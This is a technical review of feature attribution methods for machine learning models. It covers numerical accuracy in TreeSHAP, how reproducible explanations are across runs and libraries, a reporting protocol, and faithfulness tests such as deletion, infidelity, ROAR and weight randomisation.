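Relevance propagation also takes one backward pass. Its basic rule handles weighted sums, but the attention layers in language models multiply activations together and need additional rules. There is little measured evidence that it works well. *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan et al., 2025) tested a version on a model that matches social media posts to fact-checked claims. The method scored 0.641 on an average of faithfulness and plausibility, compared with 0.819 for occlusion. Since most methods scored above 0.94 for faithfulness, its lower score probably reflects poor agreement with human annotators.

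Attention weights are another option that takes little compute. In *Tokengeist*, attention-based methods found 89.5% to 94.1% of the labelled original sources in one dataset, compared with 83.2% to 84.5% for ContextCite. This shows that attention-based methods are good at finding the labelled source, but not that removing it would change the response.

### When the model already knows the answer

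A document can support an answer and still get an attribution score near zero because the model would have given the same answer without it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning three language models on cybersecurity documents. They then gave the models questions with three passages from those documents and three from documents outside the fine-tuning data. They used the scores from four attribution methods to predict which passages the model had already learned. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

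Trinh and colleagues call the attributions unfaithful when the model's weights also contain the knowledge in the passage. But a low score correctly describes the effect of removing the passage. It doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant or fails to support the answer.

A model can cite a source for an answer that came from its memory, so a citation does not show that the model used the source. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a fact that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify still gave the original fact, so those answers came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers included a citation.

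Leaving out one passage at a time did poorly at detecting when the model answered from memory, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the probability of the disputed token with and without the passages did better, with an average AUC of 0.79. Abbas and colleagues still consider this too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model had memorized rather than what it used to answer.

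For an important answer, editing the fact in the source and generating the answer again is worthwhile. The edit should be plausible, because the model may notice the change. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, often did, and in 25.7% of cases it repeated the false value but also gave the original one and objected to the source. All six models were small by current standards, so the best models may do this more often.

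### Biological sequences and graphs

For models that read DNA or proteins, a good starting point is to change each position to every alternative letter and rerun the model each time. This takes 3,000 runs for 1,000 letters of DNA and 5,700 for a protein of 300 amino acids. Every input is a possible sequence, whereas Integrated Gradients follows a straight line through mixtures such as half A and half G. Single changes can miss a pattern that occurs twice, so it helps to change whole segments too. Integrated Gradients averaged over real sequences is a fallback that takes less compute.

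Genotype models, which read the variants a person carries at many places in the genome, have a similar problem with impossible inputs. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) replaces the straight line used by Integrated Gradients with a path through genotypes observed in real people. One test removed the highest-ranked variants one by one. The new path scored 0.39 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.48, where lower is better. Kernel SHAP also scored 0.39 when its background data were observed genotypes, so standard software can do just as well with realistic background data.

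In a graph, such as a molecule or a network of payments, the features can be nodes, connections or properties of the nodes. Removing one connection at a time is the natural first choice. In a typical graph network with three layers, only nodes within three steps can affect a node's prediction, which limits the number of calls to the model. But removing a chemical bond can create an impossible molecule, so replacing a whole chemical group is often better. If the graph is too large to test each removal, gradients can rank the node properties. These recommendations follow from how the models work and have less experimental support than those for tables and images.

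### Tools that choose a method automatically

The o-MEGA tool of Kriš and colleagues searches through 11 attribution methods and their settings for the highest combined score. They tested it on 512 pairs of posts and claims, with highlights from five human annotators as the standard for plausibility. It recommended occlusion:

| Method | Agreement with annotators (plausibility) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
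| Occlusion | 0.675 | 0.963 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.627 | 0.967 |
| Plain gradient | 0.621 | 0.966 |

Occlusion ranked first because it agreed best with the annotators, although it was slightly less faithful than the other two methods. When Kriš and colleagues compared three search algorithms, all three selected the plain gradient instead. Users can change the weights, and anyone auditing a model should set the weight on plausibility to zero.

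Silva's *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection* takes a less automatic approach, using charts to help an analyst compare methods on tabular data. Ten participants said the charts gave them enough grounds to choose a method or a shortlist. Silva also proposes checking faithfulness first, then robustness, then usefulness to people. That order is sensible because it keeps analysts from choosing an attractive but unfaithful method. Neither tool has been shown to pick the more faithful method for a new model.

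### How far a benchmark ranking carries over

Comparisons of SHAP and LIME show that a general ranking would be unreliable. In *Tree-of-Evidence* (2026), a model predicted hospital deaths using only the five pieces of evidence that each method ranked highest. Its AUC was 0.801 with SHAP's choices and 0.695 with LIME's. But in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME scored 0.71 for faithfulness on house prices and SHAP scored 0.63. On wine quality, they scored only 0.31 and 0.29.

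The type of model matters as well. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measured how predictions changed when the top three features were removed. SHAP and LIME scores differed by 0.145 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for XGBoost.

The ranking of attribution methods can even reverse between two language models of the same size. Trinh and colleagues measured how far a response's log-probability fell after removing the top-ranked part of the context. On one set of questions, ContextCite beat AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leaving out one part at a time, by 64 to 39 with Llama 3 8B, but AttriBoT beat ContextCite by 100 to 62 with Qwen3 8B. A third method, TracLLM, came first in seven of nine settings when the test was whether the top-ranked passages were necessary and sufficient for a correct answer.

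Some results carry over between models. Reveal-IG was best or second best on both image networks that Murphy and Shrestha tested, although the networks have very different architectures. But the study used the same kind of photographs and the same tests for both networks, and Shanklin and colleagues stress that the choice of test also affects the results.

A benchmark is therefore most useful for making a shortlist, especially if its model, features, reference and test resemble those in the intended use. The next step is to try two or three methods on the actual model. The table gives a starting point for each setting.

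| Setting | First choice | Fallback | Cost per explained output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | Exact interventional SHAP | The same with about 100 background records | No model calls | Using path-dependent values by accident |
| Other tabular models | Exact Shapley values for up to 8 features; Leverage SHAP or Tree MSR for more | Integrated Gradients over background records | Up to 256 subsets, or about 40 per feature, times the number of background records | Too few samples |
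| Image networks | Integrated Gradients over several baselines | Covering patches | 50 or more gradients per baseline; 196 calls for patches | Credit from unrealistic images along the path |
| Text classifiers | Removing each word | Kernel SHAP or LIME | One call per word; about 1,000 for the fallback | Repeated evidence gets no credit |
| Language model, a few documents | Shapley values over documents | Leaving out one document at a time | 32 scoring calls for five documents; 6 for the fallback | Low scores for what the model already knows |
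| Language model, long context | Documents first, then sentences in the top ones | Gradients or attention | One call per document and per sentence tested; one pass for the fallback | More sentences than measurements |
| Language model, source of one fact | Editing the fact and regenerating | Token probability with and without the context | One new response; two scoring calls for the fallback | The model notices the edit |
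| DNA and proteins | Changing each position | Integrated Gradients over real sequences | 3 calls per DNA letter; 19 per amino acid | Missing repeated patterns |
| Genotypes | Kernel SHAP with observed genotypes | A path through observed genotypes | About 40 subsets per variant or group, times the number of background records | Impossible combinations of variants |
| Graphs | Removing connections or groups of nodes | Gradients for node properties | One call per removal | Impossible graphs |

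## Checking that the numbers are computed correctly and repeat

Attribution software can produce wrong numbers by approximating an integral too coarsely, losing precision in a deep tree or explaining a different output from the one the user intended. It may also rank the features differently each time it runs. These faults are easier to find than a lack of faithfulness, because the intended number has an exact definition and can be calculated for a small model.

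### The completeness residual

The cheapest check works for any method that should satisfy completeness. Add up the attributions and subtract the difference they should explain:

residual = Σφᵢ − (f(x) − output at the reference)

For the loan applicant, the interventional values give 0.21 + 0.16 − (0.80 − 0.43) = 0.

A large residual often means that the software computed attributions for a different output than the user expected. On the log-odds scale, the same applicant's attributions are 1.03 and 0.81, which sum to 1.84. Someone who expected them to sum to the 0.37 difference in probability would find a residual of 1.47. This mistake is easy to make with XGBoost because its built-in attribution function uses log-odds for yes-or-no predictions.

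With Integrated Gradients, the residual also measures the error in approximating the integral. For example, the saturating function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, has a correct attribution of 0.993. Its slope is 5e^(−5x), so a single step using the slope at the midpoint, x = 0.5, gives 0.410. Five steps use the slopes at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.953.

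| Midpoint steps | Attribution | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | −0.583 |
| 5 | 0.953 | −0.040 |
| 20 | 0.991 | −0.003 |
| 50 | 0.993 | −0.0004 |

Once the steps are small, doubling their number cuts the error to about a quarter. The result also depends on where in each step the slope is measured. With five steps, using the slope at the left end of each gives 1.571, and using the slope at the right end gives 0.578.

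A residual of zero does not prove that the attributions are correct, because errors in different features can cancel. Kernel SHAP forces its attributions to add up correctly however few subsets it samples, so the residual does not reveal its sampling errors. *QuadraSHAP* reports these errors for text classifiers with 5,000 features. With 1,000 samples, Kernel SHAP's largest error on a typical text was between 10% and 43% of that text's largest attribution, depending on the dataset.

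### Deep decision trees

TreeSHAP, the original fast algorithm for path-dependent values, is mathematically exact but loses precision in deep trees. For each leaf, it groups subsets of features by size and keeps one coefficient per size. These coefficients can become enormous, because 32 features have about 600 million subsets of size 16, and 100 features have about 10²⁹ of size 50. The algorithm then adds and subtracts the coefficients to recover each Shapley value. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, so subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers can leave mostly rounding error.

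Wettenstein and colleagues measured the completeness residual while they increased the maximum depth of boosted trees trained on pictures of clothing. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32. *QuadraSHAP* covers deeper trees, in random forests that classify short texts. Each forest returns a probability between 0 and 1, so these completeness errors at depth 100 are absurd:

| Software | Completeness error |
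|---|---|
| SHAP package and FastTreeSHAP | About 10⁹ |
| shapiq | About 10³⁰ |
| Linear TreeSHAP | 10¹⁸⁶ to 10²⁷¹ |
| QuadraSHAP | At most 10⁻¹³ |

Moderate numerical errors are more dangerous than huge ones, because nobody would publish an attribution of a billion percentage points. On synthetic data with ten features, Linear TreeSHAP's completeness error grew from 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for forests with 10 leaves to about 10 for forests with 10,000 leaves. Somewhere between those sizes, the error must be large enough to change a ranking but small enough to look plausible.

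In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) trace Linear TreeSHAP's errors to a matrix the algorithm must invert. At depth 20, inverting it can already magnify small relative errors more than 100,000 times. They tried a better-behaved matrix in a related algorithm, but its error still grew, reaching 10⁻⁸ with 35 interpolation points and 10 with 65 points.

Their more successful solution avoids the coefficients. Wettenstein and colleagues and *QuadraSHAP* also use it. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability t. The Shapley value of feature i is the expected effect of learning i, averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1. In the loan example, learning the missed payment (M) adds 0.17 if the debt (D) is unknown and 0.25 if it is known. The expected effect is therefore 0.17 + 0.08t, which averages 0.21.

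Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, calculates this average from a few well-chosen values of t. If no path in the tree uses more than d different features, d/2 values of t (rounded up) give an exact answer. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight were enough in practice, even for trees with 48 different features on a path. The calculation multiplies positive numbers of moderate size, so there are no huge terms to cancel.

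Most boosted trees are too shallow to have this problem. XGBoost, for example, limits depth to 6 by default. Random forests in the machine-learning library scikit-learn have no default depth limit, so their users need to check the residual.

### Differences between libraries, defaults and versions

Two programs can give different results for what looks like the same request. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen in the SHAP package, and the tree studies describe others.

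- The release of XGBoost that followed version 3.2.0 replaced TreeSHAP with the eight-point method. Because the SHAP package relies on XGBoost's code, upgrading XGBoost can change its path-dependent values even if the SHAP version stays the same.
- XGBoost and GPUTreeSHAP, a version of TreeSHAP for graphics processors, do some of their arithmetic with about seven significant digits. In the tests in *QuadraSHAP*, their attributions differed from more precise ones by up to 0.000002 and 0.000007. That matters only for features that are almost tied. GPUTreeSHAP also cannot handle trees deeper than 32 levels.
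- When Kernel SHAP samples subsets, its seed setting does not control all of the randomness. Setting a seed therefore does not guarantee the same result next time.
- K-means, a clustering algorithm, can summarise the background data as a few representative rows. Kernel SHAP weights each row by the size of its cluster, but Permutation SHAP, another estimator in the package, gives all the rows equal weight.
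- Models often store a category such as occupation as a set of yes-or-no columns. Filling in those columns separately can create a person with two occupations. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by explaining the original features and converting them inside the model.
- One Kernel SHAP setting limits the number of features with nonzero attributions. On heart-rhythm data with 278 features, Hwang and colleagues used a limit of ten, so a zero there could simply mean that a feature missed the cut.

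### A test with known answers

Li and colleagues trained decision trees on a dataset with 11 features and calculated Shapley values directly from the definition, which requires evaluating only 2,048 feature subsets. They then measured how far each algorithm's output was from those values. This test can find errors that cancel in the completeness residual.

Checking against exact values on a small model can also miss problems. No path can use more than 11 different features, however deep the tree is, so an algorithm that fails with 40 features may still pass. Users therefore also need to check the residual on the real model.

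The loan model makes a convenient small test. Use ten background rows, with four applicants who have both problems, four who have neither, one with only a missed payment and one with only high debt. Then explain the applicant with both problems. The result shows what the software computed:

| M gets | D gets | What the software computed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.16 | Interventional values |
| 0.195 | 0.175 | Conditional values |
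| 0.27 | 0.10 | Path-dependent values, tree splits on M first |
| 0.135 | 0.235 | Path-dependent values, tree splits on D first |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | Values with a single baseline of M = D = 0 |
| 0.225 | 0.175 | Interventional values with equal weight for the four kinds of applicant |
| 1.03 | 0.81 | Interventional values on the log-odds scale |

The first four results all sum to 0.37, so the completeness residual could not distinguish them.

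### Running the same explanation again

A correct program can still give different answers from run to run if it samples the background data. Hwang and colleagues studied this with five types of model and four tabular datasets, using separate seeds for training the model and choosing 100 background rows. In one set of runs they kept the model and changed the rows, and in the other they kept the explainer's settings and retrained the model. Each set had five runs per case, giving ten pairs to compare.

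The most striking result came from an FT-Transformer, a type of neural network for tables, on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment. When only the explainer's seed changed, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of run pairs. For 67.7% of the 9,000 test cases, the five runs did not all give the same leading feature. Kernel SHAP could evaluate every subset of the ten features, which leaves the choice of background rows as the main cause.

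The same type of model was much more consistent on two smaller datasets, where the leading feature differed in 4.4% and 5.9% of pairs. The 42.9% figure therefore shows how often the leading feature can differ, but other models may do much better. A confident prediction does not guarantee a consistent ranking. On Give Me Some Credit, rankings from several types of model varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

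For one applicant in the German Credit dataset, the model put the probability of bad credit risk at 0.94 every time, but the explanation changed between runs. In one run, the main reasons were the loan amount, existing loans and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the applicant's bank account and credit history. Over five runs, the number of existing loans ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

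### Why vector distance hid the problem

Researchers often measure stability as the distance between two attributions treated as vectors. Hwang and colleagues compared this distance with a threshold based on randomly generated attributions. For the model on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the share of run pairs above the threshold rounded to 0%, but the set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs.

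Both results are possible because small changes can reorder features with similar scores. If one run gives two features scores of 0.031 and 0.029 and the next gives them 0.029 and 0.031, the distance between the runs is only 0.003, but the top feature has changed.

The threshold was also so lenient for this dataset that the comparison could hardly have found a problem. It is calculated as if attributions had a total size of 0.4 in every dataset. By Hwang and colleagues' formula, the lowest threshold for ten features is about 0.125, but explanations based on 100 random rows differed from ones based on all the training data by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average.

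Rankings can exaggerate instability. If two features' true contributions are 0.031 and 0.029, their order matters little, and ranking them is a mistake. A useful report therefore needs the size of each gap between features and its uncertainty.

### How many background rows are enough

For interventional Shapley values, the uncertainty is easy to calculate. The attribution is the average of the attributions from using each background row as a single baseline. The loan applicant's baselines are of four kinds:

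| Background applicant | Share | M gets | D gets | M's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither problem | 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Missed payment only | 10% | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| High debt only | 10% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

M's lead averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.206. The standard error for K randomly chosen rows is 0.206/√K, which is 0.021 for 100 rows. Debt would come first in roughly 1% of runs with 100 rows and roughly 10% of runs with 25.

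If the average lead were 0.01 and the spread stayed the same, debt would come first in about 31% of runs with 100 rows. Two runs would then disagree about the leading feature 43% of the time, about as often as on Give Me Some Credit. Reducing the standard error to half that lead would take about 1,700 rows.

Hwang and colleagues found that larger samples reduced disagreement between runs but did not eliminate it. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed in 49% of run pairs with 100 random rows and 19% with 1,600. They also tried choosing 100 rows to represent the whole dataset as closely as possible, which reduced disagreement about the top feature only from 42.9% to 32.0%.

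For tree ensembles, the fast algorithms described earlier can use all the background data and avoid this sampling error. With other models, averaging several runs has the same effect as using a larger background sample. Averaging five runs with 100 separate rows each gives the same result as one run with all 500, provided each run evaluates every subset.

### Why a stable attribution can be wrong

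Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background data with K-means made their results much more repeatable but also changed the reference. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, they compared each explanation with one that used all the training data as background. The top three features differed in 89% of comparisons when the background was a K-means summary, but in only 6% when it was a random sample of rows.

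In the loan example, the best two-cluster summary reduces the past applicants to one with both problems and one with neither, each weighted 50%. Every run that finds this summary gives M 0.20 and D 0.15. Those attributions are correct for a population in which nobody has just one problem, but the values for the real population are 0.21 and 0.16. Running K-means again will never reveal the difference.

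Other errors also repeat. Integrated Gradients with a single midpoint step returns the same wrong value, 0.410, for the saturating function every time. Reusing the same 100 background rows makes an explanation reproducible, which is useful for an audit, but it hides the possibility that another 100 rows would give a different ranking.

### Retrained models with equal accuracy

Model multiplicity means that several models perform about equally well but work differently. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the data, which is 1 in half the records and 0 in the rest. A model that returns x₁ and a model that returns x₂ make identical predictions for every real record. But when both features are 1, the first model's interventional values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the second model's are the reverse. Each attribution is correct for its own model, so using more background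 rows would not reduce the difference.

Grouping the two features removes the conflict, as it does for other correlated features. Conditional values also remove it, but they do not show which feature each model uses.

Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, while resampling caused more on the two with about 45,000. A team with little data should therefore expect its explanations to change when it retrains the model, even if it calculates them exactly.

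Whether an attribution should hold across equally accurate models depends on the claim. An applicant who asks about a lender's decision needs an explanation of the model that made it, and averaging over models the lender never used would obscure that explanation. A researcher who says that a gene matters for predicting a disease is making a claim about more than one trained network, so the result should hold across equally accurate ones.

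### Small input changes and certificates

An attribution that changes sharply after a tiny change to the input is not necessarily faulty. The function discussed earlier rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. As x goes from 0.99 to 1.01, its gradient drops from 1 to 0, which correctly describes the function. The Integrated Gradients attribution changes only from 0.99 to 1.

Test changes to the inputs should be about as large as the real uncertainty in their values, such as the error of a laboratory instrument or the rounding of a reported income. If changes of that size reorder the features, the ranking is not safe to report, even if the attribution was computed exactly for the recorded values.

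A stability certificate replaces such trials with a mathematical guarantee. For example, if M and D can vary continuously, the loan model's slopes at the applicant's position are 0.5 for M and 0.4 for D. Each slope changes by at most 0.2 for every unit of change in the other feature. If both features move by less than 0.25, each slope changes by less than 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The gap of 0.1 between the slopes therefore cannot close, and the gradient's ranking cannot reverse. The certificate does not cover larger changes or show that a gradient was the right method for the user's question.

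Some certificates with similar names guarantee that the prediction will stay the same if the model is given a limited number of features beyond the top-ranked ones. The attribution could still change from run to run.

*QuadraSHAP* lets the user set a maximum numerical error and calculates in advance how many quadrature points are needed to stay within it. The method applies to models built from products of one-feature terms, including decision trees and many survival models. For a survival model with 396,065 features, an exact calculation needed 198,033 points and took 311 seconds. With a permitted error of 0.000001, the calculation needed only 41 to 53 points and took 0.36 seconds. The guarantee excludes rounding errors and any error from using a small background sample, so an attribution that meets the error limit may still change when someone draws new background rows.

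### A protocol

These steps apply to one chosen method and reference. The numerical limits are reasonable conventions, and no study has validated them.

1. Test the software on the loan model or another small model with known values, using the same versions and settings as in the real analysis. Do not continue until any difference has an explanation.
2. Calculate the completeness residual for every case. It should be less than a tenth of the smallest gap between features that the report will mention. With Integrated Gradients, keep doubling the number of steps until it is.
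3. Remove randomness where possible, by using all the background data for tree ensembles and evaluating every subset when there are few features. Otherwise, draw new background rows for each run. Five runs are enough to spot serious instability, but use 20 if someone will act on the explanation. Judging by the computing time that Hwang and colleagues report, 20 runs for one case would take about three minutes on a single graphics processor.
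4. Report each feature's average attribution and its range over the runs. Also report how often pairs of runs agree on the leading feature and on the top three. Vector distance alone is not enough.
5. For any two features that the report would rank, calculate the difference between them in each run. Rank one above the other only if the average difference is at least three times its standard error and large enough to matter to the reader. Otherwise, report a tie. If the leading feature is in a tie, withhold the ranking and list the tied features together.
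6. Change the input by realistic measurement errors 20 times, and withhold any ranking that reverses in more than one of them.
7. If the claim goes beyond one trained model, retrain at least ten times on resampled data and keep the models with similar accuracy. Report only the conclusions that hold in all of them. Even ten out of ten shows with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of such models agree.

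The number of runs matters in step 5 because five runs give a poor estimate of the standard error. If two features contribute equally, a difference of at least three standard errors will appear by chance about 4% of the time with five runs, but less than 1% with 20. Hwang and colleagues offer a simpler rule, only as an illustration, in which a feature passes if it ranks in the top three in at least four of five runs. A feature with an even chance of ranking in the top three in any given run would pass 19% of the time.

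For the loan applicant, the missed payment has an expected lead of 0.05 over the debt. With one run of 100 background rows, that lead is only 2.4 standard errors, which is too small for the lender to rank the missed payment above the debt. With 20 runs, it would be about 11 standard errors, and the lender could report the order for this reference.

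## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

A correctly computed, repeatable attribution can still be unfaithful. For most models the correct attributions are unknown, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input, the model or the training data and checking whether the results fit the attribution. Each test requires choices that can determine which method scores best.

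### Deletion and insertion curves

The most popular tests come from *RISE* (2018). Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Replace the top-ranked ones with a neutral value, such as grey pixels, and record the model's output.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the original input is left.
4. Plot the output against the share of features removed and measure the area under the curve. A small area is good, because it means that the output fell quickly.

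Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. Both tests need only the model's outputs.

In the loan example, suppose that removing a missed payment (M) or high debt (D) sets it to 0.

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Area | Outputs during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M first | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.425 |
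| D first | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.375 |

The best possible deletion area is 0.375, but a random order averages 0.400, so an area means little without a random ranking for comparison. The curves also depend only on the order of the features, so attributions of 0.21 and 0.16 get the same score as attributions of 100 and 1.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier no longer detects the bird at all. That is right if the predicted probability stays near 1 and then collapses. But a probability that starts at 0.54 and falls steadily to 0 gives the same area, so it helps to look at the curve as well.

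### Inputs the model has never seen

The main criticism of deletion and insertion is that they test the model on half-blanked images, which are unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, and the original network failed largely because the images were unfamiliar, so a deletion curve can fall steeply even when the pixel ranking is worthless.

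*AttributionLab* (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a controlled setting where the correct attributions were known. Insertion, deletion and a related test called Sensitivity-N agreed much less with the correct attributions when the model responded unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs.

The choice of replacement value can also change the ranking of methods. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods using 11 replacements, including black pixels, noise and local averages. The deletion rankings changed greatly from one replacement to another. The insertion rankings were more stable, but for a bad reason, since about 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images. Insertion begins with an almost empty image, so it favours whichever method makes the image recognisable in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score came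 from fairly realistic images.

Picard and colleagues prove that the replacement affects which attribution methods are optimal, even for linear models. Take f = 2x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ should rank first. If the test adds equal amounts of noise instead, x₁ should rank first because noise in x₁ changes the output twice as much. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients are optimal with the zero replacement, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal with the noise, though all four describe the model correctly.

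One reply is to use a generative model to fill the gaps left by removed features realistically, but this can make a correct attribution look wrong. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, but the generative model replaces it with more snow, so the output hardly changes.

The paper proposes constructing a replacement image that produces no activity in the network's last hidden layer. This image removes more information than the standard replacements and stays closer to the training data, but each network needs its own.

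Another solution is to train the model on inputs with gaps. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked tokens, so a masked token is a normal input for it. Its benchmark results came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a good solution for anyone building a new model, but it doesn't help an auditor with an existing one. The auditor's best option is to use several replacements and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

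### Infidelity

Deletion tests only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, also tests the sizes of the attributions:

INFD = E[ ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input x, and φᵢ is the attribution per unit of feature i. The sum Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. The tester draws many changes, runs the model on each altered input and averages the squared differences between the predicted and actual falls. A lower average means the attribution predicts the effects of these changes more accurately.

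The table applies this to the loan applicant, with removed features again set to 0. The last row swaps the two Shapley values, which makes the ranking wrong.

| Attributions for M and D | Remove one feature | Remove both | All three removals, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values or Integrated Gradients (0.4, 0.3) | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0067 |
| Gradient or occlusion (0.5, 0.4) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.0133 |
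| Swapped Shapley values (0.3, 0.4) | 0.020 | 0 | 0.0133 |

Which method gets the best infidelity score depends on which removals the test includes. When it includes all three, the attribution that ranks the features wrongly scores the same as occlusion, because infidelity measures the size of the errors and occlusion counts the features' joint effect twice.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. The gradient has the lowest infidelity for tiny changes to single features, occlusion for removing one feature at a time, and Shapley values for removing sets of features when the sets are given certain weights. They also derive a formula for the best attribution under almost any distribution of changes. In the last column, attributions of about 0.433 and 0.333 would score 0.0044, which is better than every row.

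Critics can fairly object that the tester's choice of changes determines which method scores best. But the choice also forces the tester to specify what the attribution should predict, which is useful if done before seeing the results. For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches, because scattered missing pixels take away little information when their neighbours remain. Large changes still produce unfamiliar inputs, so infidelity does not avoid the off-distribution problem.

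### Removal with retraining

Hooker and colleagues tackle that problem directly with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

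If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the top-ranked features are removed and the model is retrained. The test can take a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods on three datasets and trained five networks for each setting, for a total of 1,350 networks. For a small table of loan data, though, retraining may take only seconds.

They checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

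Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking on the photographs. Two other methods did far better. One averages the squares of many noisy gradients, and the other takes their variance.

The main weakness of ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. In the earlier example, two features always match, and the model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. An attribution that gives all the credit to x₁ is correct, but it looks worthless under ROAR because a model retrained without x₁ uses x₂ and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues reply that testers should measure accuracy at many levels of removal and look for a sudden drop when the last copy of the information is removed. This works, but the drop reflects the information in the dataset, so ROAR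 is better suited to studying data than to auditing a particular model.

ROAR is also biased towards blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found this bias in both ROAR and a related test called ROAD. The attribution method proposed in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps closed the gap, even though smoothing adds no information about the model. Smoothing probably helps because a network can predict scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot recover a whole missing patch. A fair random control for a smooth map is therefore a set of randomly placed patches of similar size.

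### Randomising weights and labels

Randomisation tests change the model and keep the input fixed. Adebayo and colleagues introduced them in 2018, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two versions.

Two tests check whether an attribution map depends on what the network learned. The first replaces the trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last layer towards the input, and computes a new map after each replacement. Each new map is compared with the original by rank correlation or a measure of visual similarity. The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the properly trained network. In either test, a map that hardly changes does not depend much on what the network learned.

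*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods in the original study fully passed both tests. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps whether the network was trained on real or random labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that Guided Backpropagation gave a similar map even after every layer was randomized.

The textbook presents passing the test as necessary for a good method. Passing is not sufficient, because a method that used the model's weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass.

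*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that failing the test may not prove much either, because the choice of task can confound the result. If an image contains one digit on a blank background, for example, any network can respond only to the digit, so maps for trained and random networks may look alike with any method. The study used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed clearly from a random network's maps. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

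Another problem is that the test randomises the last layer first. The early layers stay intact for most of the test and still detect the same edges and textures, so some similarity between the maps is legitimate. Picard and colleagues cite later work on this dispute, including a 2023 paper by Binder and colleagues on the shortcomings of randomising from the top down and a 2024 attempt by Hedström and colleagues to repair the weight test. The measure of similarity also matters, since some numerical measures in the original study detected a change between maps that looked almost the same.

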